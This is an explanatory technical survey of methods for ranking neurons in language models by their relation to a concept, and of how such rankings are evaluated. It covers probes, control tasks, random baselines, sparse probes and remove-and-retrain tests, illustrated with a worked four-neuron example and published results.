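# Metrics and protocols for comparing neuron ranking methods

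## Neuron rankings and why the probe that made one cannot judge it

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them from layer to layer. Each of the twelve layers in BERT, a language model from Google, produces a vector of 768 numbers for every word in a sentence. Each position in the vector is a neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation for that word. Some neurons follow recognisable properties of text. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) describes a neuron in a translation model that was activated most strongly by ten words, nine of them names of months and the other "presidential".

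A neuron ranking method takes a concept, such as past versus present tense, and ranks all the neurons in a layer by how strongly each is related to it. The first k neurons are called the top k. Researchers use these rankings to steer a network's output by changing a few neurons, to shrink the network by removing the rest, or to learn where it stores a piece of information. But different methods often produce different rankings for the same network and concept, so researchers have to decide which to trust. Early studies mostly did this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations, and often used the same probe that had produced the ranking.

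### How the methods rank

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts from the sum. A neuron with a large weight moves the sum more, so the simplest ranking sorts neurons by the absolute size of their weights. This text calls any such ranking Linear. Dalvi and colleagues trained their probe to minimise

−Σ log P(correct label | activations) + λ1 Σ|w| + λ2 Σw²

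where w runs over the weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The λ1 term, known as the L1 or lasso penalty, charges for absolute size and drives many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a few specialised neurons. The λ2 term, the L2 or ridge penalty, charges for squares, so the probe pays less if it spreads weight over a group of correlated neurons than if it loads everything on one. The combination of the two is the elastic net.

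For a concept with many labels, such as part of speech, the probe learns one weight per label for each neuron, and the ranking method has to merge them. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues select the highest-weighted neurons that together make up a few percent of the label's total weight. They pool these neurons across labels, then raise the percentage and append the newly selected neurons to the ranking. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) objected that this gives every label an equal share of the places in the ranking, even if one label depends on ten neurons and another on two. Their version of Linear averages each neuron's absolute weights over the labels.

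Weights are unreliable evidence, however. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, point out that they depend on the correlations between neurons, the neurons' variances and the penalty. Their method instead scores sets of neurons by how well a probe predicts from them. It builds the set greedily, first choosing the best single neuron, then adding whichever remaining neuron works best with it.

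With an ordinary probe, each trial means training a new classifier. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) works through the count for BERT: 768 probes for the first neuron, 767 for the second, and so on, which comes to 37,175 for the top 50. (Antverg and Belinkov put the cost of a full greedy order at d! trainings for d neurons. The sum is d(d+1)/2, or 295,296 for BERT. That is still far too many.)

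Torroba Hennigen and colleagues escape the cost with a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of the concept they fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, to the activations h of the words that have that value. Bayes' rule turns these into predictions:

p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ p(h | v′) p(v′)

To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one deletes the other neurons' entries from μ_v and their rows and columns from Σ_v. Because each value has its own covariance, the boundary between two values can be a parabola, a hyperbola or an ellipse, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always flat. The Gaussian ranking selects neurons greedily by the log-likelihood of held-out words, which penalizes confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. Its main weakness is the assumption that activations are Gaussian. The same paper shows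 two neurons that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but that the method missed because their joint distribution was not Gaussian. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* keeps the greedy search but replaces the Gaussian with one trained probe that accepts any subset of neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov also proposed Probeless, a ranking that doesn't use a probe. It computes each neuron's average activation for every label, adds up the absolute differences between these averages over all pairs of labels, and sorts the neurons by this sum. With two labels, the score is the absolute difference between two means. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the Probeless score as the mean over words with the concept minus the mean over the other words, with no absolute value. A neuron whose activation drops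 sharply whenever the concept appears can therefore rank first under the absolute version and last under the signed one.

Thresholded intersection over union (IoU) also works from activations alone. It sets a threshold for each neuron, such as a high percentile of its activations, and marks the words whose activations exceed it. The score is the number of marked words that have the concept, divided by the number of words that are marked, have the concept, or both. The measure comes from Mu and Andreas, who used it to find a rule describing a given neuron. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that these rules combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Fan and colleagues instead start from a concept and rank the neurons for it. Computer vision research still uses the measure to describe neurons, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*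 (2025) reports average scores such as 0.19 and 0.12, well below the perfect score of 1.

All of these methods start from a concept and look at activations. Gradient-based attribution starts from an output. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) takes the probability P that a language model gives to the correct answer, moves one neuron from zero up to its actual activation a, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

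Attribution = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P′ is the derivative of P with respect to that neuron. If nothing else changes, the integral is P(a) − P(0), the probability with the neuron as it is minus the probability with the neuron at zero. In practice, a sum over a few steps approximates the integral. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses 20 steps and keeps the five highest-scoring neurons for each image. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) locates neurons in language models with a variant that can start from a baseline other than zero. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at its actual value takes less computation and gives the same result whenever the output is a linear function of that neuron. Fan and colleagues leave attribution out of their comparison because it finds neurons for an output class, while the methods they compare take a concept as input.

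### Four neurons, two opposite orders

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far these methods can diverge. Let the concept z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let u be an independent fair coin, also +1 or −1. The network has four neurons and one output:

n1 = z, n2 = 3z, n3 = u, n4 = uz

y = n1 + n3·n4 = z + u²z = 2z

The last step holds because u² is always 1. The output depends only on the concept, even though two of the neurons depend on the coin.

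Probeless compares each neuron's average at z = +1 with its average at z = −1. Neuron n1 goes from 1 to −1, a difference of 2, and n2 goes from 3 to −3, a difference of 6. Neurons n3 and n4 average zero in both cases. So n2 ranks first, n1 second, and the other two tie for last.

For Linear, a probe that predicts z exactly needs weights with w1 + 3w2 = 1 and nothing on n3 or n4. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3, which gives 0.10, compared with 0.11 for n2 alone and 1 for n1 alone. An L1 penalty selects n2 alone, with weight 1/3. The elastic net falls in between. As λ1 grows relative to λ2, the weight on n1 shrinks, and it reaches zero once λ1 is a third of λ2. All these probes predict z perfectly, but so does the probe that puts a weight of 1 on n1 and ignores n2, which would reverse the order. Neuron n2 ranks first only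 because it carries the same signal on a larger scale, so it needs a smaller weight and incurs a smaller penalty. This is the sensitivity that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had warned of.

IoU ignores scale, so with a threshold at zero and z = +1 as the concept, n1 and n2 both score 1. Neurons n3 and n4 are above the threshold half the time regardless of z, so a quarter of cases fall in the intersection and three quarters in the union, and each scores 1/3. A neuron with no information therefore scores 1/3 here, since IoU has no natural zero. Greedy Gaussian selection must also start with n1 or n2, since either one separates the classes by itself, but it has no basis for choosing between them.

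Attribution uses the gradient of y, which is 1 for n1, 0 for n2, n4 for n3, and n3 for n4. Multiplying each gradient by the neuron's activation gives z, 0, z and z, with absolute values 1, 0, 1 and 1, so n2 ranks last. The scores add up to 3z although the output is 2z, because n3 and n4 each get credit for the whole of their product.

| Method | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
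| Probeless | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | n2 |
| Linear, L2 penalty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | n2 |
| Linear, L1 penalty | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | n2 |
| IoU, threshold at zero | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | n1 and n2 |
| Gradient × activation, size | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | n1, n3 and n4 |

### Encoded and used

The methods measure two different relations between a neuron and a concept, which the literature calls encoding and use, so none of the rows contains an error. A set of neurons encodes a concept if one can predict the concept from their activations. The network uses the neurons for the concept if changing them changes its output with respect to that concept.

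Neuron n2 encodes z perfectly, since its sign is z. But n2 does not appear in the formula for y, so setting it to any value leaves the output at 2z. A concept can therefore be encoded in a neuron that the network doesn't use. The network does use n3, because flipping its sign changes the output to z − z = 0, which removes every trace of the concept. Yet n3 is a random coin flip independent of z, so n3 alone predicts z no better than chance. The same is true of n4, because uz is +1 half the time whichever value z has. The network can therefore use a single neuron that does not encode the concept on its own.

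The restriction to single neurons matters because the product of n3 and n4 is z, so the two together do encode it. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives the same kind of example to show how scoring variables one at a time can fail. It places four clusters of points at the corners of a square and assigns opposite corners to the same class, so neither coordinate alone separates the classes, but the two together do so easily. Probeless and IoU score each neuron on its own and cannot detect such a pair. Greedy Gaussian selection could in principle detect it, but only if one of the two neurons had already been selected without the other.

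Antverg and Belinkov found that the information multilingual BERT encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not identical. The Probeless ranking usually scored lower than other rankings when evaluated with probes, yet the neurons it selected were the most effective at changing the model's output in most cases.

### A probe marking its own work

Researchers usually judged a ranking by training a probe on all the neurons, deriving an order from it, and then having the same kind of probe predict the concept from only the top k neurons. They reported the accuracy of those predictions as the quality of the order. In one version, Dalvi and colleagues left the trained probe unchanged and set all but a tenth of the activations to zero. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all neurons, 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth.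 They concluded that the ranking was "correct for the task at-hand".

But the probe's own weights determined which neurons were ranked at the bottom. Neurons with small weights add little to the probe's sum, so the probe will do badly when only those neurons are kept. The result therefore shows only which neurons the probe relies on. In the four-neuron network, for example, the L1 probe predicts z from n2/3. Its accuracy is perfect when only n2 is kept, but when only n1 is kept, its sum is always zero and its predictions are no better than guessing. By this test n1 is as worthless as the coin n3, even though n1 equals z.

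Dalvi and colleagues also trained a new probe on the selected neurons, which fixes this fault because the new probe can find the signal in n1. But accuracy still depends on both the ranking and the probe that reads the selected neurons, which makes it hard to compare ranking methods. If the Linear probe with the Linear ranking scores lower than the Gaussian probe with the Gaussian ranking, the difference could come from the probe, the ranking or both. This is the first of two pitfalls that Antverg and Belinkov describe, since either a good classifier or a good ranking can raise accuracy enough to hide weakness in the other.

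Suppose both probes receive the same two neurons, n3 and n4. A linear probe trained in the ordinary way ends up with zero weights and is right half the time. The Gaussian probe fits a separate covariance to each class, and the covariance of n3 and n4 is +1 when z = +1 and −1 when z = −1, so it classifies every example correctly. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the probes, not the ranking. With real text, a flexible probe can also score highly by memorising which words carry which label. To address this problem, Antverg and Belinkov paired every ranking with both probes, including the one that had not been used to make it.

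Even a probe that produced none of the rankings may be similar to the probes that produced some of them. Fan and colleagues trained an unregularized linear classifier to predict parts of speech from the 30 BERT neurons that each method ranked highest. Accuracy averaged 0.95 for the ridge ranking, 0.93 for lasso, 0.92 for Probeless and 0.91 for IoU. They took this as a sign that evaluating with a classifier favours rankings that come from classifiers. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the ridge ranking had simply found neurons with more linearly readable information, and the gap between lasso and Probeless is only 0.01. A more serious problem is that randomly chosen neurons reached 0.81 with 30 neurons and 0.92 with 100. The best ranking scored 0.98 with 100 neurons, only 0.06 more than random selection.

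Accuracy is also a poor way to choose between rankings from one family. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of penalties and noted that the penalty directly controls the final ranking, yet accuracy stayed between 93.4% and 94.0% for all settings up to 0.00001. Similarly, the L1 and L2 probes in the example are both perfectly accurate, but n1 is important in only one of their rankings.

### No answer key

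Nobody has the right answer for a trained network, which rules out the simpler method of checking each ranking against it. Fan and colleagues argue that there is "no single correct answer", because different sets of neurons can carry the same concept. In the example, n1 alone, n2 alone, and the pair of n3 and n4 each determine z. An annotator asked to mark "the" neurons for z would have to pick one of these sets arbitrarily.

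Even if the best k neurons are defined as those from which the best possible predictor makes the fewest errors, they are hard to find. There are about 10^79 ways to choose 50 neurons out of 768. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and Antverg and Belinkov both describe the search as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Both cite *Computing Optimal Subsets* by Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues (2007), whose proof concerns choosing a best subset under preferences in general, not probes specifically. Guyon and Elisseeff cite a separate proof, by Amaldi and Kann, for selecting variables.

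In *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, Peña and Nilsson study the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from each subset of features. Adding a feature can never raise this rate. They prove that for any strict ordering of the subsets by error rate that respects this constraint, some probability distribution produces that ordering. A search that skips even one subset of size k may therefore have skipped the best one, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. This is a worst-case result, and the activations of a language model may well be easier to search. But a greedy method is still not guaranteed to find the best subset, and there are too many subsets at this scale to check its result by brute force.

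The theorem also means that a single order may not give the best set at every size. In a ranking, the top 1 is part of the top 2, which is part of the top 3, but the best sets of each size need not be nested in this way. Suppose n1 and n2 in the example are replaced with one neuron, n5, that equals z 90% of the time and is wrong at random otherwise. The best single neuron is n5, with an error rate of 10%, because n3 or n4 alone gives 50%. The best pair is n3 and n4, which makes no errors. An order that starts with n5 cannot have the best pair at the top, and an order that starts with n3 or n4 does not have the best single neuron first. A comparison between rankings therefore has to state its k, because one method can win at k = 1 and lose at k = 2 even when both measurements are correct.

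## Encoded information, tested by retraining probes on the top neurons

The usual way to test a ranking is to train a new probe on the activations of the top k neurons alone and measure how well it predicts the concept on held-out words. The experimenter repeats this for larger values of k and plots accuracy against k. To compare two rankings, the experimenter uses the same kind of probe for both and checks which curve rises earlier. The test doesn't use the network's output, so it measures only what the neurons encode.

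In the four-neuron network, the results for each set of neurons are as follows.

| Neurons given to the probe | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| n1 alone or n2 alone | 100% | 100% |
| n3 alone or n4 alone | 50% | 50% |
| n3 and n4 together | 50% | 100% |

Probeless puts n2 first, so its curve starts at 100% and stays there, even though the output does not depend on n2. The attribution ranking ties n1, n3 and n4 for first place. If the tie-break puts n3 and n4 ahead of n1, a linear probe scores 50% at k = 1 and k = 2 and 100% at k = 3, while a nonlinear probe reaches 100% at k = 2. A comparison of rankings therefore has to use the same type of probe for every ranking, and should preferably be repeated with a different type.

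### Two probes, seven rankings

Antverg and Belinkov ran this comparison on two language models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. They used nine languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish) and 13 grammatical attributes, including tense, number, gender, case and part of speech. Not every language has every attribute. With activations from layers 2, 7 and 12, this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model. They dropped any label with fewer than 100 distinct words, mostly to exclude function words such as pronouns, which a probe can memorise.

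For each combination they built seven rankings: Linear, Gaussian and Probeless, the same three in reverse, and a random order. They trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the top k neurons of each ranking, for k up to 150. The reversed rankings are deliberately bad, so they should come last in any sensible test.

Within a single probe, it did. Both probes scored significantly higher with an original ranking than with the random one, and significantly higher with the random one than with a reversed one. Across probes the picture was less orderly. A clustering algorithm, set to find three groups, sorted the 156 sets of curves into these patterns:

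- **Standard.** In almost half of the combinations, every original ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed one, whichever probe read the neurons.
- **Gaussian probe ahead.** Beyond a certain k, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear probe with its own ranking.
- **Linear probe ahead.** The Gaussian probe broke down early, and the linear probe beat it even with a random or reversed ranking. Russian animacy in layer 2 of XLM-R is an example.

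In the last group, the Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell as k grew, in places below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Adding neurons cannot remove information, so a falling curve indicates a problem with the probe. Here the activations were far from Gaussian, and each added neuron introduced another distribution that the probe fit poorly.

Testing each probe only on its own ranking would thus have led to opposite conclusions in the last two groups, and neither conclusion would have been about the rankings. The Gaussian probe was more accurate overall, and significantly more accurate than the linear probe on six of the seven rankings at k = 10 and on five of the seven at k = 50 and at k = 150.

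Holding the probe fixed makes it possible to compare the rankings. For small k, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but for larger k its own ranking worked better. This fits how the two rankings are made. The Gaussian ranking selects neurons greedily, which directly optimises the first few, whereas a weight in the linear probe reflects a neuron's contribution alongside all 767 others. But greedy selection examines a shrinking fraction of the possible sets as k grows, and the Gaussian assumption makes it miss some informative neurons. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

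### Memorised words

The Gaussian probe succeeds partly by memorising words' usual labels. If a probe can identify a word from the activations, it can learn that word's usual label and will then score well on part of speech, even if the neurons encode no grammatical information.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, drawn from the same 45 tags and with about the same frequencies as the real ones. The word keeps that tag in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only learn them by memorizing the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

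On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and a probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.3%. On the control task they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the other, though they tagged words almost equally well. Dropout, the most popular way to limit the complexity of such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points and lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points.

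Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two sets of activations. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second ELMo layer than on the first, 96.6% against 97.2%, but more selective, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it. A comparison between two neuron rankings could reverse in the same way if one ranking favours neurons that identify words.

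In Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe with every ranking once k was large enough. Most of the part-of-speech combinations were in the group where the Gaussian probe was ahead. Part of speech is also where memorising helps most, because many of the words are function words with a fixed tag.

However, neurons can have low selectivity even when they encode the real information. In the four-neuron network, a control task can treat each of the four combinations of z and u as a word and give it a random label. A probe on n2 can recover z but not u, so it cannot separate the two words that share a value of z. Half the time their labels agree and it gets both right; otherwise it gets one right. Its control accuracy averages 75%, for a selectivity of 25 points. The pair n3 and n4 identifies all four words, so a flexible probe scores 100%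 on both tasks and its selectivity is zero. This pair determines z exactly as well as n2 does, but has lower selectivity because it also encodes u.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a real case of this kind. Its probe, which reads out a property by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a probe can get no help from the model's representations when the labels are random.

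*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, and the best possible model for the control task only memorises each word's tag. The control task therefore differs from the real one in other ways besides lacking grammar.

Recent work uses the same idea with a control based on position instead of word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Since earlier positions succeed more often, a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.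 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. A control for a neuron ranking also has to match the shortcut available in the data, which is word identity for part of speech but may be sentence position or topic for another concept.

### How far random neurons get

A simpler control is to train the same probe on randomly chosen neurons, as Fan and colleagues did in their part-of-speech comparison. Their full results, averaged over all layers of BERT, show how the advantage of top-ranked neurons over random ones changes with k.

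| Top neurons used | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge (L2) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso (L1) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Lead of ridge over random | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The best ranking's lead over random selection falls by more than half between 30 and 100 neurons. At k = 100, IoU's accuracy of 0.95 would probably look good on its own, but it is only 0.03 above random selection. Part of the drop is a ceiling effect, since accuracy cannot exceed 1. Ridge's error rate is about a quarter of random selection's at both ends of the table (5% against 19%, then 2% against 8%). The ranking still helps at k = 100, but the accuracies are so close to 1 that rounding them to two decimals makes good rankings hard to tell apart.

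Fan and colleagues interpret the random row as evidence that the classifier can memorise the task. The same result would also occur if the concept were spread over many neurons, so that any hundred of them carried most of the information about it. Running a control task on the same random neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

An experiment on hallucination, in which a language model states something false, supports the second explanation. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked neurons in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by how much their average contribution differs between questions that the model goes on to answer truthfully and questions on which it hallucinates. They report AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With several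 thousand neurons per set, the results were:

| Neurons given to a linear probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The ranking beats its own reverse by more than 0.2 in every model but still does worse than random selection, so the reversed ranking is too weak a baseline. It selects the neurons with the least information, many of which hardly vary, and nearly any other selection does better. The top neurons may also encode much of the same information. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect such overlap among the high-ranked neurons of the later layers, and a method that scores neurons one at a time has no way to prevent it. In the four-neuron network, Probeless ranks n2 first and n1 second, although n1 adds no information to n2.

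The ranking did help for small sets. The same researchers compared the top 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. This matching matters because the middle and later layers carry more of the signal, so a ranking can beat unmatched random sets just by favouring those layers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the average random set at every size in all three models, with the largest lead at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen.

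Comparisons between rankings therefore need small values of k, where the choice of neurons still makes a difference, and a random baseline at each value. Results at a single large k mainly measure how redundant the layer is. The whole curve is better than any one point because the order of the rankings can change with k.

### Sparse probes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with small values of k for k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k nonzero weights. They trained these probes for more than 100 features, from verb tense to programming language, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Because many of the features are rare, they measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

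They compared several ways to choose the k neurons, each time training a new logistic regression on the chosen ones. Mean difference is Probeless for a concept with two values. L1 weights are a form of Linear. Mutual information estimates how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons for a linear classifier and can prove that it has found it. These are the average scores, taking the best layer for each model and feature:

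| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

At k = 1, the best method leads random selection by 0.26, and the four methods are within 0.014 of each other. Almost any method finds a useful neuron, and the one that needs the least compute does as well as the one that needs the most. The best method's lead over random selection falls to 0.15 at k = 8.

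Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as an answer to Antverg and Belinkov's worry that the quality of a probe and the quality of a ranking get mixed up. If the search provably returns the best set of neurons, a low score cannot result from poor selection. The guarantee was narrower in practice because, to save time, they searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped after a minute, a limit the search often reached. From k = 6 on, ranking neurons by L1 weights scored higher than optimal sparse probing. The guarantee also covers only one kind of linear classifier, trained with one penalty. Neurons n3 and n4 would have been excluded from the search because their mean differences are zero, but a linear classifier could not have used them anyway.

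Sparse probes also tend to leave out duplicates. If n2 is in the set, adding n1 doesn't improve the prediction, so a search for the smallest good set may drop it. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this and suggest removing the neurons already found and searching again. A neuron's absence from a sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't encode the concept.

Later results do not settle which selection method is best, because the order depends on the data as well as on k. In the table above, mean difference is slightly ahead at k = 1 and 2, and L1 weights are ahead from k = 3. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison on data with correlated concepts and found the reverse. L1 weights did better for small k, and mean difference generally overtook them between k = 5 and k = 10.

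*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared L1 selection with a ranking by each neuron's own AUC, on the task of telling machine-written text from human text. The two methods chose largely different neurons. For text from GPT-4, MPT, Mistral and LLaMA, keeping only the 58 to 74 neurons from L1 selection lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, while keeping only the 238 to 784 neurons from the AUC ranking lowered it by 0.52 to 6.90 points. The study replaced all other neurons with their averages and reused a linear probe trained on the full layer, rather than retraining the probe on each set. This favours neurons that a linear probe selected, and retraining would show how much of the gap remains.

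*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of neurons and learned features. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one layer of a language model using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron or feature with the largest absolute mean difference and trained a probe on it. Single neurons matched or beat the transcoder in all eight language models, although many researchers expect transcoder features to match concepts better than neurons do. The average lead in AUC ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the layer for each task by its test score, which inflates the figures for both neurons and transcoders.

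In a follow-up that is more informative about the test itself, they probed for 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", and single neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988. But the text on which each chosen neuron was most active contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the transcoder features. The probe only had to separate "social security" from the other examples in its dataset, and a neuron that responds to hundreds of unrelated phrases can do that if those phrases are absent from the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that neurons that almost perfectly detected a compound word were also active on a wide variety of other text.

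The near-perfect score is correct for the dataset, where the neuron does encode the phrase, but it doesn't show that the neuron is specific to the phrase. The choice of negative examples determines how much specificity a probe test can detect. For example, a neuron for people in general will do well on a "politician" dataset that contrasts politicians' names with random words, and a neuron for politics in general will do well on one that contains only names.

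### Removing the top neurons and retraining

The reverse test removes the top-ranked items and measures how much a retrained model can still do. The best-known version comes from image classification, where the items are pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further.

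Researchers retrain because a network behaves unpredictably on images unlike any it was trained on. With 90% of pixels removed at random, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held enough information for that accuracy, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network.

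Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four depend on a signal z:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label positive when z > 0

Here a is zero except in its first four entries, η is noise shared by all 16 features, d sets how strongly each feature picks it up, and ε is separate noise in each feature. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12, or 75% of the features, and began removing the informative ones. They concluded that the test gives the correct result with retraining.

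Retraining gives the right answer if the question is where the information about z lies. But the fall without retraining also reflected the original model's use of the 12 features. A least-squares model gives them weight because they reveal η, which it can then subtract from the other four. Removing them brings back the noise they were cancelling. A retrained model can do without them because the remaining four features are enough to estimate both z and η. Retraining therefore tests what a model could still learn from the remaining features rather than what the original model relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is no longer the one that produced the ranking, though they consider a drop in accuracy good evidence that the removed inputs had informed the original.

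The four-neuron network shows the same shift. Setting n1 to zero halves the output from 2z to n3·n4 = z, but retraining the last step can restore 2z by doubling that product. By the retrained score, n1 doesn't matter, although the original network uses it. Likewise, a retrained linear probe for z loses no accuracy when n2 is removed, because it can use n1 instead, and a nonlinear probe loses none even when both are removed. Redundancy therefore hides important neurons in this test until the last copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring at many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

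A good ROAR score also does not show that a ranking reflects the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two coin flips, X1 and X2, and a label equal to X1. Suppose an attribution method faithfully reports which flip each model treats as important, and for half of the models this is X2. The method gets a bad score because the label remains fully predictable when the test removes X2. A constant ranking that always puts X1 first carries no information about any model, but it gets a perfect score because removing X1 always makes the label unpredictable.

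The same effect appears in real images. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The benchmark gives better scores for removing solid patches than for removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 28% when half of each image was removed as one random rectangle, compared with 71% when half was removed as random single pixels.

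Some of these problems do not apply to neurons. Blurring has no counterpart, because the neurons in a layer have no neighbours in the way pixels do. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, since they differ from image to image. A neuron ranking removes the same neurons for every input, so their absence provides no such clue. The coin-flip argument still applies, so a ranking computed purely from the correlation between activations and labels can outscore one that correctly describes the network's behaviour in a retraining test.

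### Scores without a trained probe

If trained probes are the problem, neurons can instead be scored directly by how well their activations match the presence or absence of the concept across inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that 19 earlier studies all did some version of this, with different formulas for the match. Those studies mostly tested whether a verbal description fits a given neuron, but the same score can rank neurons for a given concept, as the IoU and difference-between-means rankings do.

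Some formulas can't tell a correct description from one that is too broad or too narrow. Take a neuron that is active on pictures of pets, and a dataset with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of the neuron's active pictures that fit the description is 100% for "pet" but also for "animal". The share of pictures fitting the description on which the neuron is active is 100% for "pet" but also for "dog". Only a measure that penalises both errors, such as IoU, singles out "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision, because they predict the neuron from the concept. For a probe, which predicts the concept from the neuron, the names are the other way round.)

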